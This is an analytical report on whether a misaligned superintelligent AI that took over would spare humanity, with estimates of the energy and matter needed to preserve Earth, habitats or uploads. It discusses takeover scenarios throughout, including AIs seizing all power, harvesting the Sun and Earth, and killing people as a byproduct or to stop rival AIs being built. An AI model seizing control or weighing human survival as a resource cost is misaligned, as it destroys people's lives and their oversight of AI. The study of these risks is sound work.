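# Would sparing humanity cost a misaligned AI only a tiny fraction of its resources?

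## The argument that humanity would be cheap to spare

Many researchers expect companies to build AI systems far more capable than any person, and some of them fear that such systems could take control of the world from humans. One common argument that humans would survive this is that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so an AI that could have all the rest would have little reason to take Earth too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reply that people would not be safe just because sparing them would take few resources. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks it matters a great deal that sparing humanity would take so little, because even a very weak motive could be enough to decide whether people live or die. Carl Shulman, who has written about advanced AI since the 2000s, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood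 Research, an AI safety organization, largely agree with Christiano.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, made most of the argument from scale around 2017, before this dispute began. In a speech summarized in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted that AIs would notice, as humans did long ago, that most resources lie in space, outside Earth's thin biosphere, and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In an interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he added that superintelligent AIs would be interested mainly in one another, as frogs are in other frogs, and that people do not kill ants just for being less clever.

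Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, called the claim standard among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that wants AI progress to go as fast as possible. His essay began as a reply to a tweet. According to the version on MIRI's site, the person who wrote the tweet denied that anyone could make an AI care about humans and relied only on the size of the solar system.

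Ugo Bardi gives a fuller version of the argument in *The Limits to AIs*, which he wrote "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, and which was online by June 2026. He expects humans and AIs to compete for land on Earth, since farms and solar panels both need it. But a panel in orbit near Earth receives 1,360 watts per square meter, with no night or weather, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. He therefore expects AIs to move to space and leave most of the planet to people. In his forecast, AIs still keep some equatorial land and mine whatever minerals are left, while a smaller human population lives with less technology.

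### Misaligned, indifferent, and hungry for resources

A misaligned AI has goals that go against what its developers intended. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) uses the term only for egregious cases in which no other group of humans controls the AI either. By "takeover" he means that such AIs seize effectively all the power of every civilization that started on Earth, without getting it through deals with humans that the AIs then largely honor.

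Neither definition mentions killing anyone. An indifferent AI is a misaligned AI that gives human survival no weight, for or against. An AI that wanted to fill space with computers against its developers' wishes, but mildly preferred that the developers not die, would be misaligned but not indifferent. Much of the disagreement between Soares and Christiano is about how likely that kind of AI is.

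Both sides expect a powerful AI to gather resources on a huge scale, and the reasoning does not depend on the AI having a particular goal. An AI that wants to prove theorems can use more computers, and one that wants to preserve some arrangement forever can use more defenses. Both take matter and energy. Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI's goals have a hundred parts and only one can always be advanced a little with a little more energy, the AI has a reason to collect all the energy it can.

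The Sun is the obvious first source of resources. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun, could capture much or all of its light. Yudkowsky and Soares usually call this a "Dyson sphere" or "shell". Other stars and galaxies offer more resources, but the expansion of the universe steadily carries distant galaxies out of reach. Soares observes in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a civilization that develops faster can therefore reach more of them. An AI with goals on that scale would want a lot of resources and have a reason to hurry.

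Some people reject this picture, including the economics writer Noah Smith. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes, he argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content, and would then have no use for endless energy or land. That would remove much of the concern if every powerful AI did it, but a single one that didn't would be enough to bring the problem back.

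### Two arguments that sound alike

People who say that humanity would be cheap to spare may have either of two arguments in mind. Call one the abundance argument. It says that an AI with no interest in us has no need of what we have:

1. Space holds vastly more matter and energy than Earth.
2. A superintelligent AI could reach those resources, and could use them without ruining Earth along the way.
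3. The AI is indifferent to humans.
4. An indifferent AI that has plenty elsewhere leaves alone what it does not need.

The argument concludes that the AI leaves Earth alone. Premises 1 and 2 concern physical facts, while 3 and 4 concern motives. Nobody disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is much weaker than it looks, because an AI can kill everyone on Earth without wanting anything on Earth. Soares notes that the biosphere freezes if a Dyson swarm takes the sunlight. Christiano, replying to him, thinks it more plausible that the byproducts of very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate first.

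The most serious problem is in premise 4, which treats the AI as choosing between Earth and everything else. An AI that can always use more resources can, as Soares says, harvest both. It would have reason to harvest Earth if Earth's resources were worth more than the effort of collecting them, even if far more were available elsewhere. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a billionaire who would never miss $77 but won't give it to a stranger for that reason alone.

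Premise 4 can be repaired. One critic, replying to *The Sun is big* on LessWrong, the web forum where most of this debate has taken place, observed that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no reason to, because the gain would not justify even the small effort required. An AI might likewise leave people alone if fighting them would use more resources than it could get from their atoms. This premise is better than the original, but it drops the appeal to the size of space, and it works best against an AI that attacks people for what they own. An AI that puts collectors around the Sun for its own purposes harms people as a side effect. Unless humans could make the collectors themselves hard to build, the AI would have to make an extra effort to spare us.

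The weak-motive argument is different. It says that because the price is so small, even a very weak reason to spare us will win:

1. Keeping humans alive would cost the AI only a minute fraction of all the resources it will ever have.
2. The AI has some reason to keep humans alive, and would give up at least that fraction for it.
3. No stronger reason pushes the other way, such as a dislike of humans or the needs of a war with another AI.
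4. The AI actually gets around to acting on a reason this small.

The argument concludes that humans survive. Premise 1 is about physical facts and the others are about motives, although premise 3 also depends on the AI's situation. Greenblatt lists premise 4 among the ways the argument could fail. He says human organizations are bad at carrying out minor priorities that take very few resources and differ from their main work, and he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that AIs would be too. He suggests that the reason in premise 2 might come from the AI itself caring a little, or from someone else, such as an alien civilization, compensating it for keeping humans alive.

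The size of the universe matters to this argument because the more resources an AI will eventually have, the smaller the fraction it must give up to spare humanity, and the weaker the motive it needs. Yudkowsky asks why anyone who could make an AI care about humans would need the solar system to be large, since 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would power every living human body. That is a fair question for someone who thinks we can make an AI care a lot. It has less force against Christiano, who asks how little an AI could care and still let people live.

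The two arguments also make incompatible assumptions about the AI. The abundance argument assumes the AI does not care about humans at all, while the weak-motive argument assumes it has at least a tiny reason to want them alive. Refuting the abundance argument therefore does not refute the weak-motive argument, and evidence that AIs will be slightly kind does not support the claim that indifferent ones are harmless.

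People switch between arguing that sparing humanity would take few resources and arguing that an AI would care about us. Bardi spends most of his essay on energy and minerals, then closes with the hope that superior minds are merciful by nature and that AIs will remember who made them. Yudkowsky complains that his readers do the same. When he argues that a large solar system does not protect Earth, they answer that AIs will love us like parents, and he expects that if he rebutted that, they would return to the size of the solar system.

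### The debate since 2023

Soares's 2023 post was only about why an AI that was truly indifferent to humans, and to sentient life generally, would destroy all life that came from Earth. Besides the resources in the biosphere and the loss of the Sun, he gave an unrelated reason. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and an AI may find it easier to remove them than to guard against that.

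In his reply, Christiano asked for numbers and guessed that killing humans would gain an AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He argued that even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain, so the question was whether the AI would have such a preference, which the post had not addressed. Shulman agreed with nearly all of this. He added that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies, so anyone who tells the public that everyone will almost certainly die should have good grounds for that specific claim.

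Soares answered that the thread had moved away from his topic. He added a sentence at the top of the post to state its scope and granted, for the third time by his own count, that the case for expecting human extinction also requires that AIs be unlikely to care about us at all. He believes this too, but did not argue for it there. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

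The same thing happened again in September 2024, with an essay by Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #83: The Mask Comes Off*, a weekly survey of AI news, traces the essay to a shorter exchange on Twitter and restates the claim it attacks as the idea that AIs will leave Earth alone because doing so would be cheap. That wording fits either argument. Yudkowsky's own target was the abundance argument, and he closed by insisting that he was refuting only one bad step. Readers on LessWrong still disagreed about what he had tried to show. Some thought the essay was about trade, since much of it explains why humans could not expect to buy their sunlight from a superintelligence. Others objected that he had not addressed Christiano's case at all. His choice of a narrow target seems reasonable, but the essay's title states that superintelligences will not spare Earth, and refuting the abundance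 argument is not enough to support that.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, revived the question. Greenblatt had first drafted his notes to argue that an AI takeover would kill many more people than someone else expected, but he thinks the book predicts too many deaths. He agrees with Soares that AIs with effectively all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion. But he finds it implausible that takeover makes universal death overwhelmingly likely. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction.

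These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. They still show that defenders of the weak-motive argument take little comfort from it. Christiano, too, put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50%. Survivors of a takeover would still have permanently lost control of the future.

### A fraction of what?

Whether sparing humanity would take only a tiny fraction of an AI's resources depends on what counts as the total. If the AI has only Earth, leaving the planet as it is means giving up everything it has. If the total is the Sun's output, leaving Earth its daylight means giving up Earth's share of that light, which Yudkowsky puts at about half a billionth. If the total is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach, one planet's daylight is a negligible share. The larger loss then comes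 from delay, because an AI that takes care not to kill people on Earth probably grows more slowly at first and reaches distant galaxies later. Greenblatt thinks this loss would probably be well under a billionth of the total.

Both figures are roughly a billionth or less, but they are fractions of different totals. Yudkowsky's is the share of the Sun's light that the AI would give up for as long as it lets sunlight reach Earth. Greenblatt's is a one-time loss, caused by a delayed start, measured as a share of everything the AI could ever reach.

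A small fraction can also be a large amount. One reader of Greenblatt's notes asked him to suppose that preserving Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion. That galaxy would still contain something like a hundred billion stars. Whether an AI would consider this a small loss depends on whether its concern for humans grows with its wealth or stays fixed, which we can't determine from the physics.

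The resources needed depend just as much on what the AI is supposed to spare. Greenblatt ranks three possibilities. Preserving Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic damage to its environment, would take the most resources. Keeping human bodies alive would take less, and an AI with only a slight motive to do so might boil the oceans while it kept people in a shelter. Keeping people only as uploads, with their minds copied from their brains and run or stored on a computer, would take the least. He suggests that this might use about a trillionth of all resources, perhaps less.

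Not everyone would call that survival. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection. Soares is stricter. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but if it acted on this by building an improved imitation of humanity, he would still say it had killed us. He doesn't rule out that people get some small future on an asteroid that an AI has turned into a computer. So two people could agree on every physical estimate and on what the AI wants, but still disagree about whether it would spare humanity. The appeal to scale is meant to show that AIs will leave Earth alone, but that option would use the most resources of any on Greenblatt's list, and the estimate of a trillionth is for uploads.

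## How much energy and matter it takes to keep people or the Earth alive

Keeping humanity alive uses energy and matter for as long as an AI preserves people or the Earth. The AI might leave the Earth as it is, move people into habitats built in space, or keep only uploads. Leaving the Earth alone usually takes the most resources. The figure people quote for it, about half a billionth of the Sun's light, covers only the light that lands on the planet. It excludes the planet's own mass and the light that a real Dyson swarm would lose by making room for Earth.

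### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. When its light has travelled as far as Earth, it has spread over an imaginary sphere whose radius is the distance d from the Sun to Earth, and whose area is 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius. So Earth's share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth's radius R is 6,371 km and its distance from the Sun d is 149.6 million km, so R / 2d is about one part in 47,000. The square of that, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ or 0.45 billionths, is the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts. Yudkowsky gives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He took the number from an OpenAI model and checked only its order of magnitude, but it is correct. It also roughly matches the *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, which puts the area of a shell at Earth's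 distance at around 600 million times Earth's surface area. Earth's disc has a quarter of the area of its surface, so it would cover about one part in 2.4 billion of the shell, or 0.42 billionths.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) puts the Sun's output at 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts and human energy use in 2019 at 18.5 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Earth receives about 175,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output but more than 9,000 times what people use. That is nearly 22 megawatts for each of eight billion people. Almost all of it lands on oceans, deserts and forests, or bounces off clouds.

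### Bodies, food and habitats

Yudkowsky's other figure is 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts for each of eight billion people. A hundred watts is about 2,000 kilocalories a day, so this is a fair estimate of the power human bodies use. It is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. But it is much too low as an estimate of the power needed to keep people alive, because people eat plants, or animals that eat plants, and plants turn only a tiny fraction of the light that falls on them into food.

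A rough correction to Yudkowsky's figure (own arithmetic) assumes that crops turn 1% of the light they get into edible food, which is optimistic for a field but perhaps not for a well-run greenhouse. Each person then needs 10 kilowatts of light for food. Heating, air, water, manufacturing and everything else add 2.3 kilowatts, which is what people use now if Smith's 18.5 terawatts are shared among eight billion. The total is about 12 kilowatts per person, or roughly 100 terawatts for everyone, which is over 120 times Yudkowsky's figure. But it is still only 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, and about one part in 1,800 of the light that reaches Earth. In space near Earth's orbit, nine square meters of sunlight would supply one person, and a square 270 km on a side would supply everyone.

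The assumptions could easily be off by a factor of ten, because collectors lose energy and a sealed habitat needs machines to do some of what the Earth does naturally. Even at ten times the power, habitats for everyone would use less than a hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Habitats need even less matter. If each person required 1,000 tonnes of structure, most of it radiation shielding, all of humanity would need 8 × 10¹⁵ kg. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) gives the mass of the asteroid belt as 2 × 10²¹ kg, so this would take about four millionths of the belt. The Earth has about 750 billion tonnes of material for every living person. Most of that does little for anyone except supply gravity, which a habitat can imitate by spinning.

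Moving people to space habitats would also take energy. Harry says it takes 63 megajoules to lift one kilogram out of Earth's gravity. Lifting a tonne for each person (the person and some belongings and supplies) would take about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 50 minutes, and real launches would waste several times that. This would be negligible for an AI with a large swarm, but might not be for an AI with only the Earth. Habitats would save people, but only those animals and plants that the AI chose to bring.

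### Storing and running uploads

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that an uploaded mind would need around 100 terabytes, based on the number of connections in a brain. The densest storage it considers reasonable is a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom serve as the bits, at 5 × 10²² bits per gram. Eight billion people would then fit in about 130 grams of diamond. At the density of DNA, which nature already achieves, they would take about 7 kg. Stored minds use almost no energy, so an AI could keep everyone this way indefinitely with very few resources, though they would experience nothing until the AI ran them.

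Running simulations of people takes far more energy. *Welfare Biology and AI: The AI Eats the Sun*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what it would take to simulate the evolution of animals, and its figures can also be applied to people. It assumes that each neuron needs ten million operations a second, and that a swarm using all the Sun's light, with computers about as efficient as today's best, could do 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, so running everyone at normal speed would take about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the swarm's capacity (own arithmetic). That is about 330 watts a person, three times what a human body uses but far less than it takes to grow that person's food.

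That number could be much lower or higher. Today's computers use at least a million times the theoretical minimum energy, so better ones might need far less. But the post also considers simulations that follow individual molecules, which take about a billion times as much computing. If an upload has to be that detailed for the person to survive, running everyone would take about seven millionths of the Sun's output, roughly 15,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Uploading people would therefore save energy only if a coarser copy is good enough.

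Greenblatt guessed that keeping people as uploads would take a trillionth of everything an AI could ever reach. Running people neuron by neuron would take less than a trillionth of the power of just one star. So if his guess is roughly right, something else must account for most of that trillionth, presumably the effort and delay of keeping people alive until the AI has scanned them.

### A hole in the swarm

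Suppose the AI builds a swarm around the Sun at Mercury's distance and wants Earth to keep getting daylight. Yudkowsky's figure assumes that the AI leaves a hole in the swarm. *The AI Eats the Sun* points out that the hole would have to move with Earth. If it can't, the AI must leave a gap all the way around, wide enough to let sunlight reach Earth throughout the year. The post calculates that this gap would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, compared with only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a moving hole.

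Both of these figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light from every part of its face reaches us. The beam that lights the Earth therefore starts out as wide as the Sun and narrows to the Earth's width. At Mercury's orbit, 39% of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the beam is still about 858,000 km across, so a hole there must be that wide to let through all of the Earth's normal sunlight.

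Redoing the sum with the Sun's real width (own arithmetic), the radius of the hole is

ρ = R☉(1 − r/d) + R(r/d)

where R☉ is the Sun's radius and r is the distance of the swarm from the Sun. The hole's share of the swarm is (ρ / 2r)², which comes to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. A fixed band takes up ρ / r of the swarm, or 0.7%. The moving hole is about 30,000 times as large as Yudkowsky's figure, because only one part in 30,000 of the light that passes through it hits the Earth. The rest goes by on either side. His billionaire, who had $170 billion, would be giving up not $77 but $2.3 million for a moving hole, and nearly $1.3 billion for a fixed band.

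The result depends heavily on the collectors' distance from the Sun. Harry assumes a much closer swarm, at ten times the Sun's radius, where even a moving hole would let out 0.23% of the Sun's light. With the swarm at nine-tenths of Earth's distance, a moving hole would let out less than a ten-millionth of the light.

The fixed band also probably can't exist. Anything in free orbit around the Sun, including the Earth, moves in a plane that passes through the Sun, and any two such planes cross in a line through the Sun. So every collector must pass through the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each trip around, and no choice of orbits leaves a band around that plane empty. The AI could keep the band empty only by using collectors that don't orbit, such as films weighing about a gram per square meter that are held up by the pressure of sunlight.

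The remaining option is a moving hole, which requires collectors to keep out of the sunlight headed for Earth. They could move aside, as *The AI Eats the Sun* suggests, or perhaps just turn edge-on as they cross the beam. A collector orbiting in the same plane as Earth would have to do this for around six and a half hours every 116 days, and most others would do it less. The post counts the extra thrusters and sensors among the resources needed to spare Earth, but a dense swarm needs steering anyway to avoid collisions. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) reports an estimate by Lacki that, without working guidance, collisions begin after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, that is about 88 days. An AI that can prevent those collisions already has most of what it needs to keep a hole pointed at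 Earth.

The AI could also recover most of the light that misses Earth by placing collectors beyond Earth's orbit, which would bring the loss close to the original 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Mirrors could keep the loss similarly small without a hole in the swarm. A single flat mirror in the swarm would waste most of its light, since sunlight spreads out as it travels, but curved mirrors and a second set near Earth could send the planet little more than the light it receives now. The LessWrong question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* suggests that an AI nice enough to leave Earth alone can probably redirect some sunlight to it using few resources.

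The AI could instead turn sunlight into electricity and use it to power a lamp. Harry describes a laser array, 15 km across, that would reproduce the spectrum of sunlight and deliver as much light as Earth gets now. If only a third of the energy remained after conversion, this would use about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. Good engineering could therefore come close to the minimum of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a simple hole in a swarm at Mercury's distance would lose much more.

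None of this matters much while the swarm is incomplete, because an AI with only enough collectors to cover half the sky can leave a gap for Earth just by arranging them differently.

### Would Earth freeze or overheat?

*The AI Eats the Sun* agrees with Soares that the biosphere would freeze. It says temperatures would fall toward those of deep space, with the surface freezing in months and the oceans over centuries. But a Dyson sphere in a steady state must send out as much energy as it takes in, as Wright (2023) stresses in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. If it uses that energy for computing, all of it ends up as heat.

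A complete sphere at Mercury's distance would settle at about 630 K, or 360°C (own arithmetic), and would glow in the infrared. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much energy as it does now. The sky would be dark, and plants would die because they can't live on infrared. But Earth would stay far warmer than deep space, perhaps somewhere around the freezing point of water. Working out the surface temperature would take a climate model, since air absorbs much of the infrared before it reaches the ground.

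Earth would get colder if the AI sent energy out of the solar system or stored it, or if it pointed its radiators elsewhere. If a third of the energy never came out as heat, Earth's absolute temperature would fall by about a tenth. That would take the average from 15°C to about −13°C before any knock-on effects. People with power and shelter could survive this, though crops and most wild species could not. (Waste heat from industry on Earth itself is a separate danger, and an earlier one.)

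A hole on its own would instead make Earth far too hot. If Earth gets ordinary sunlight through the hole and also the infrared glow from the rest of the sphere, it receives twice as much energy as it does today. Its absolute temperature would then rise by about 19%, or more than 50°C, again before any knock-on effects.

Fixing this seems to require few resources. A flat radiator gives off almost no heat edge-on, so panels lying parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit would send very little toward Earth. The AI could also put a mirrored screen between Earth and the swarm, with a window to let sunlight through. At half a million kilometers from Earth, the screen would need a radius of about 216,000 km, giving it about 3.5 millionths of the swarm's area. Harry proposes a larger shade, 350,000 km in radius, at the same distance to protect Earth when the Sun becomes a red giant.

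An Earth-like place could be kept cool even inside a very hot Dyson sphere. *On the possibility of the Dyson spheres observable beyond the infrared spectrum* (2018) considers a shell at 1,000 K with a region kept at 300 K behind a meter of graphene. With the paper's inputs and an area equal to the Earth's surface, about two millionths of the Sun's output would leak through as heat (own arithmetic). Graphene conducts heat very well, so a proper insulator would let much less through.

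Some designs do require a lot of resources to spare Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied a sphere made of solar cells, which work badly when hot. pv magazine reports that at Earth's distance the cells would run at around 400 K, with a best possible efficiency of 25%. Keeping the cells cooler requires a bigger sphere. Peters concluded that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit, but Earth would then receive heat from the sphere on every side as well as sunlight. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere of this kind would warm Earth by 140 K.

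Peters's alternative is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sky and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about 40% of the mass of Mercury, and would produce 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity, or 4% of the Sun's power. An AI that had the material for a complete sphere but stopped at 22% would give up 78% of its possible output.

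But that loss comes from putting solar cells in the one arrangement where every extra panel heats the Earth. Peters also chose the size of the partial sphere with the solar system's supply of material in mind, so not all of the missing output is due to protecting Earth's climate. An AI also need not use solar cells. Wright finds that the best use of a limited mass of material is generally a very small and hot sphere, which would lie well inside Earth's orbit. Heat engines could in principle work at temperatures that would ruin solar cells. An AI that built this way would still have to get light to Earth and keep excess heat off it, but it could do both without giving up most of its power.

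### Earth's matter

Sunlight is only part of what an AI gives up by leaving Earth alone. The planet doesn't use up its rock and metal, but it does tie them up. Smith lists the masses of the four rocky planets, and the Earth has slightly more than half of the total:

| Planet | Mass (10²⁴ kg) | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.33 | 3% |
| Venus | 4.87 | 41% |
| Earth | 5.97 | 51% |
| Mars | 0.64 | 5% |

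If the giant planets are included, Earth makes up only about 0.2% of the planets' total mass, since Jupiter alone has over 300 times Earth's mass. Earth's mass is about three millionths of the Sun's.

That last figure is over 6,000 times larger than Earth's share of the sunlight, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. So if an AI values matter as well as energy, the sunlight share seriously understates what it gives up by leaving the planet whole, even with perfect mirrors.

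Which of these totals is relevant depends on what material the AI can reach and use. Gas giants are hard to take apart. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* repeats Freeman Dyson's estimate that dismantling Jupiter and rearranging its matter would take the Sun's entire output for about 800 years. Pulling the Earth apart would take the same output for about a week (own arithmetic). Smaller bodies are easier still, but most groups of them have little total mass. Harry puts the asteroid belt at less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass, and Jupiter's moons together at about a fifteenth. The Oort cloud, a halo of icy bodies around the solar system, may hold more than three Earth masses, but it begins about 2,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. For a long time, the Earth might therefore make up about half of the rock that an AI could easily use.

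An AI could still build a swarm without using Earth. *The AI Eats the Sun* describes Armstrong and Sandberg's design as taking about half of Mercury, and suggests that a thin film could do the same job with less than a hundredth of that. Wright expects a complete sphere to have several layers' worth of material, but even five layers of the heavier design would take less than the combined mass of Mercury and Mars. Earth's matter would then be useful mainly for computers, spacecraft and defenses, or as a reserve. It is hard to say how much more an AI could do with twice as much rock but the same amount of sunlight. An AI that is short of energy might gain little, while one that wants to build as many durable objects as possible might be able to build nearly twice as many.

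### If the AI takes the Sun apart

All of this assumes that the Sun keeps shining. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would take it apart. The theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory depend on its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Over the next five billion years, the Sun will radiate only about 0.03% of the energy in its mass (own arithmetic). An AI that wants as much computing as possible therefore has a reason to turn the Sun into machines and stored fuel instead of only collecting its light.

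A less drastic way to save the Sun's fuel is to surround the Sun with a mirrored shell that sends all its light back. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) calculates that the Sun would swell, its center would cool, and it would burn more slowly. With a shell about as wide as Earth's orbit, it could last until ordinary matter decays. An AI that was saving the Sun for later might prefer this method. Earth would be dark with either method, and leaving a hole in a swarm would no longer be the obvious way to light it.

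Earth would need an artificial light source and fuel to power it. Harry describes such a system for keeping the Earth habitable after the Sun dies. Reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets would fuse helium and hydrogen, and lasers would send the energy to Earth as artificial sunlight. The giant planets hold enough fuel to do this for nine million billion years. Harry says the reactors would burn 300 kg a second, but his figure for the energy per kilogram implies about 1,300 kg. Even at the higher rate, five billion years of daylight would take fuel equal to about a ten-billionth of the Sun's mass.

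The lamp would therefore use few resources. Earth's own mass is three millionths of the Sun's, nearly 30,000 times the mass of the fuel. But a little over 1% of the Sun consists of elements heavier than helium, which is more than 4,000 times the mass of the Earth. An AI that could extract those elements would have much less use for Earth's rock.

Earth would also need something to orbit. If the AI kept the Sun's material inside Earth's orbit and spread it out evenly, the gravitational pull on Earth would hardly change. Removing the material slowly would make Earth drift outward. Harry's simulation removes 13% of the Sun's mass over about five billion years, and Earth ends up 15% farther out. If the AI quickly removed more than half of the mass, Earth would leave the solar system, so the lamp would have to travel with it.

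It is unclear how soon any of this could happen. *On Eating the Sun* expects it within 10,000 years and calls that conservative. Harry uses an earlier estimate that 1% of the Sun's output could lift 5 × 10¹⁹ kg off it each year. At that efficiency, removing the Sun would take around 400 million years even with its whole output. To do it in 10,000, an AI would have to fuse hydrogen it had already lifted and use the energy to lift more, releasing energy far faster than the Sun does. Nothing obvious in physics forbids that, but the AI would need some way to get rid of an enormous amount of heat.

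### Cost by option and by denominator

The table compares the options for eight billion people, using this report's own calculations. Power and matter have separate columns because combining them would require knowing what the AI wants them for. The last column shows each option's share of the Milky Way's power or mass, whichever is larger, using Armstrong and Sandberg's count of 250 billion stars and treating each star as another Sun. They estimate that the visible universe has 200 billion times as many stars, although an AI starting from Earth could reach only some of them.

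| Option | Share of the sunlight that reaches Earth | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the rocky planets' mass | Share of the Sun's mass | Share of the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth as it is, with precisely aimed light | 100% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 51% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Earth as it is, with a moving hole at Mercury's distance | 100% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 51% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
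| Earth as it is, with a fixed band at Mercury's distance | 100% | 0.7% | 51% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| People in built habitats | 0.06% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Uploads, running neuron by neuron | 0.0015% | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | depends on the computers | depends on the computers | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ (power only) |
| Uploads, in storage | almost none | almost none | 1 × 10⁻²⁶ | 6 × 10⁻³² | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

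## Earth as the only factory in the first years

Most of the entries in the table above would be negligible for an AI with collectors all around the Sun, but an AI that had only just taken over would have no collectors there. Every major mine, power station, chip factory and launch site is on Earth, and people now use about 20 terawatts, or one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. Industry would have to double about 44 times to use the Sun's whole output (own arithmetic).

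Each generation of machines builds the next, so a setback at the start delays every later stage. An AI that gives up a tenth of its factories on the first day, and then grows as fast as before, finishes 0.15 of a doubling time late. If it doubles every month, that is less than five days. If keeping people alive made growth a tenth slower throughout, the AI would finish almost five doubling times late. The worst kind of setback is a limit that stops growth for a while. Earth has such a limit because it can shed only so much heat while staying cool enough for people.

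### By-products before the swarm

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considered the by-products of rapid industrial growth a much greater danger to people than a Dyson swarm, and the order of events supports him. Industry on Earth could make the planet unlivable after about ten doublings, while a swarm would need more than 37 to intercept 1% of the Sun's light, and Earth need not lose even 1% of its sunlight before then.

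An AI could clean up most by-products if it were willing to make some effort. It could capture carbon dioxide, bury poisons and leave farmland alone. Heat is harder to deal with, because nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat and no filter removes it. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, against 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat is a minor problem now, but six more doublings of energy use would make it roughly equal to that greenhouse warming.

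Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". He added that the views of people at MIRI, which he finds implausible, would suggest a delay of hours or days. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI down by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

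Neither gives a calculation. Christiano says that the answer depends on how the takeoff in AI and industry unfolds, and that he hasn't thought about it much. Both guesses rest on the expectation that an AI's industry would double very quickly and would not stay on Earth for long. A rough calculation of the heat limit shows how much each expectation matters.

### The heat limit

Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 122,000 terawatts, and radiates the same amount back to space. Suppose industry adds P terawatts from a source such as nuclear fusion. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat as well. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so temperature increases only with the fourth root of the power. Starting from today's average of about 288 K (15°C), the new average is

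T = 288 × (1 + P / 122,000)^(1/4)

Waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight is about 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times the power people use now. The Earth's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it radiates, so 1% more heat warms it by about 0.25%, or 0.7 K. To hold the warming to 3 K, industry must keep its waste heat below 4.2% of the absorbed sunlight, or about 5,200 terawatts. Three degrees on top of existing warming would hurt a great many people but would not come close to killing everyone.

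If no humans had to survive, the limit would depend on how much heat the machines could tolerate. The table shows the formula's results for several levels of waste heat (own calculations).

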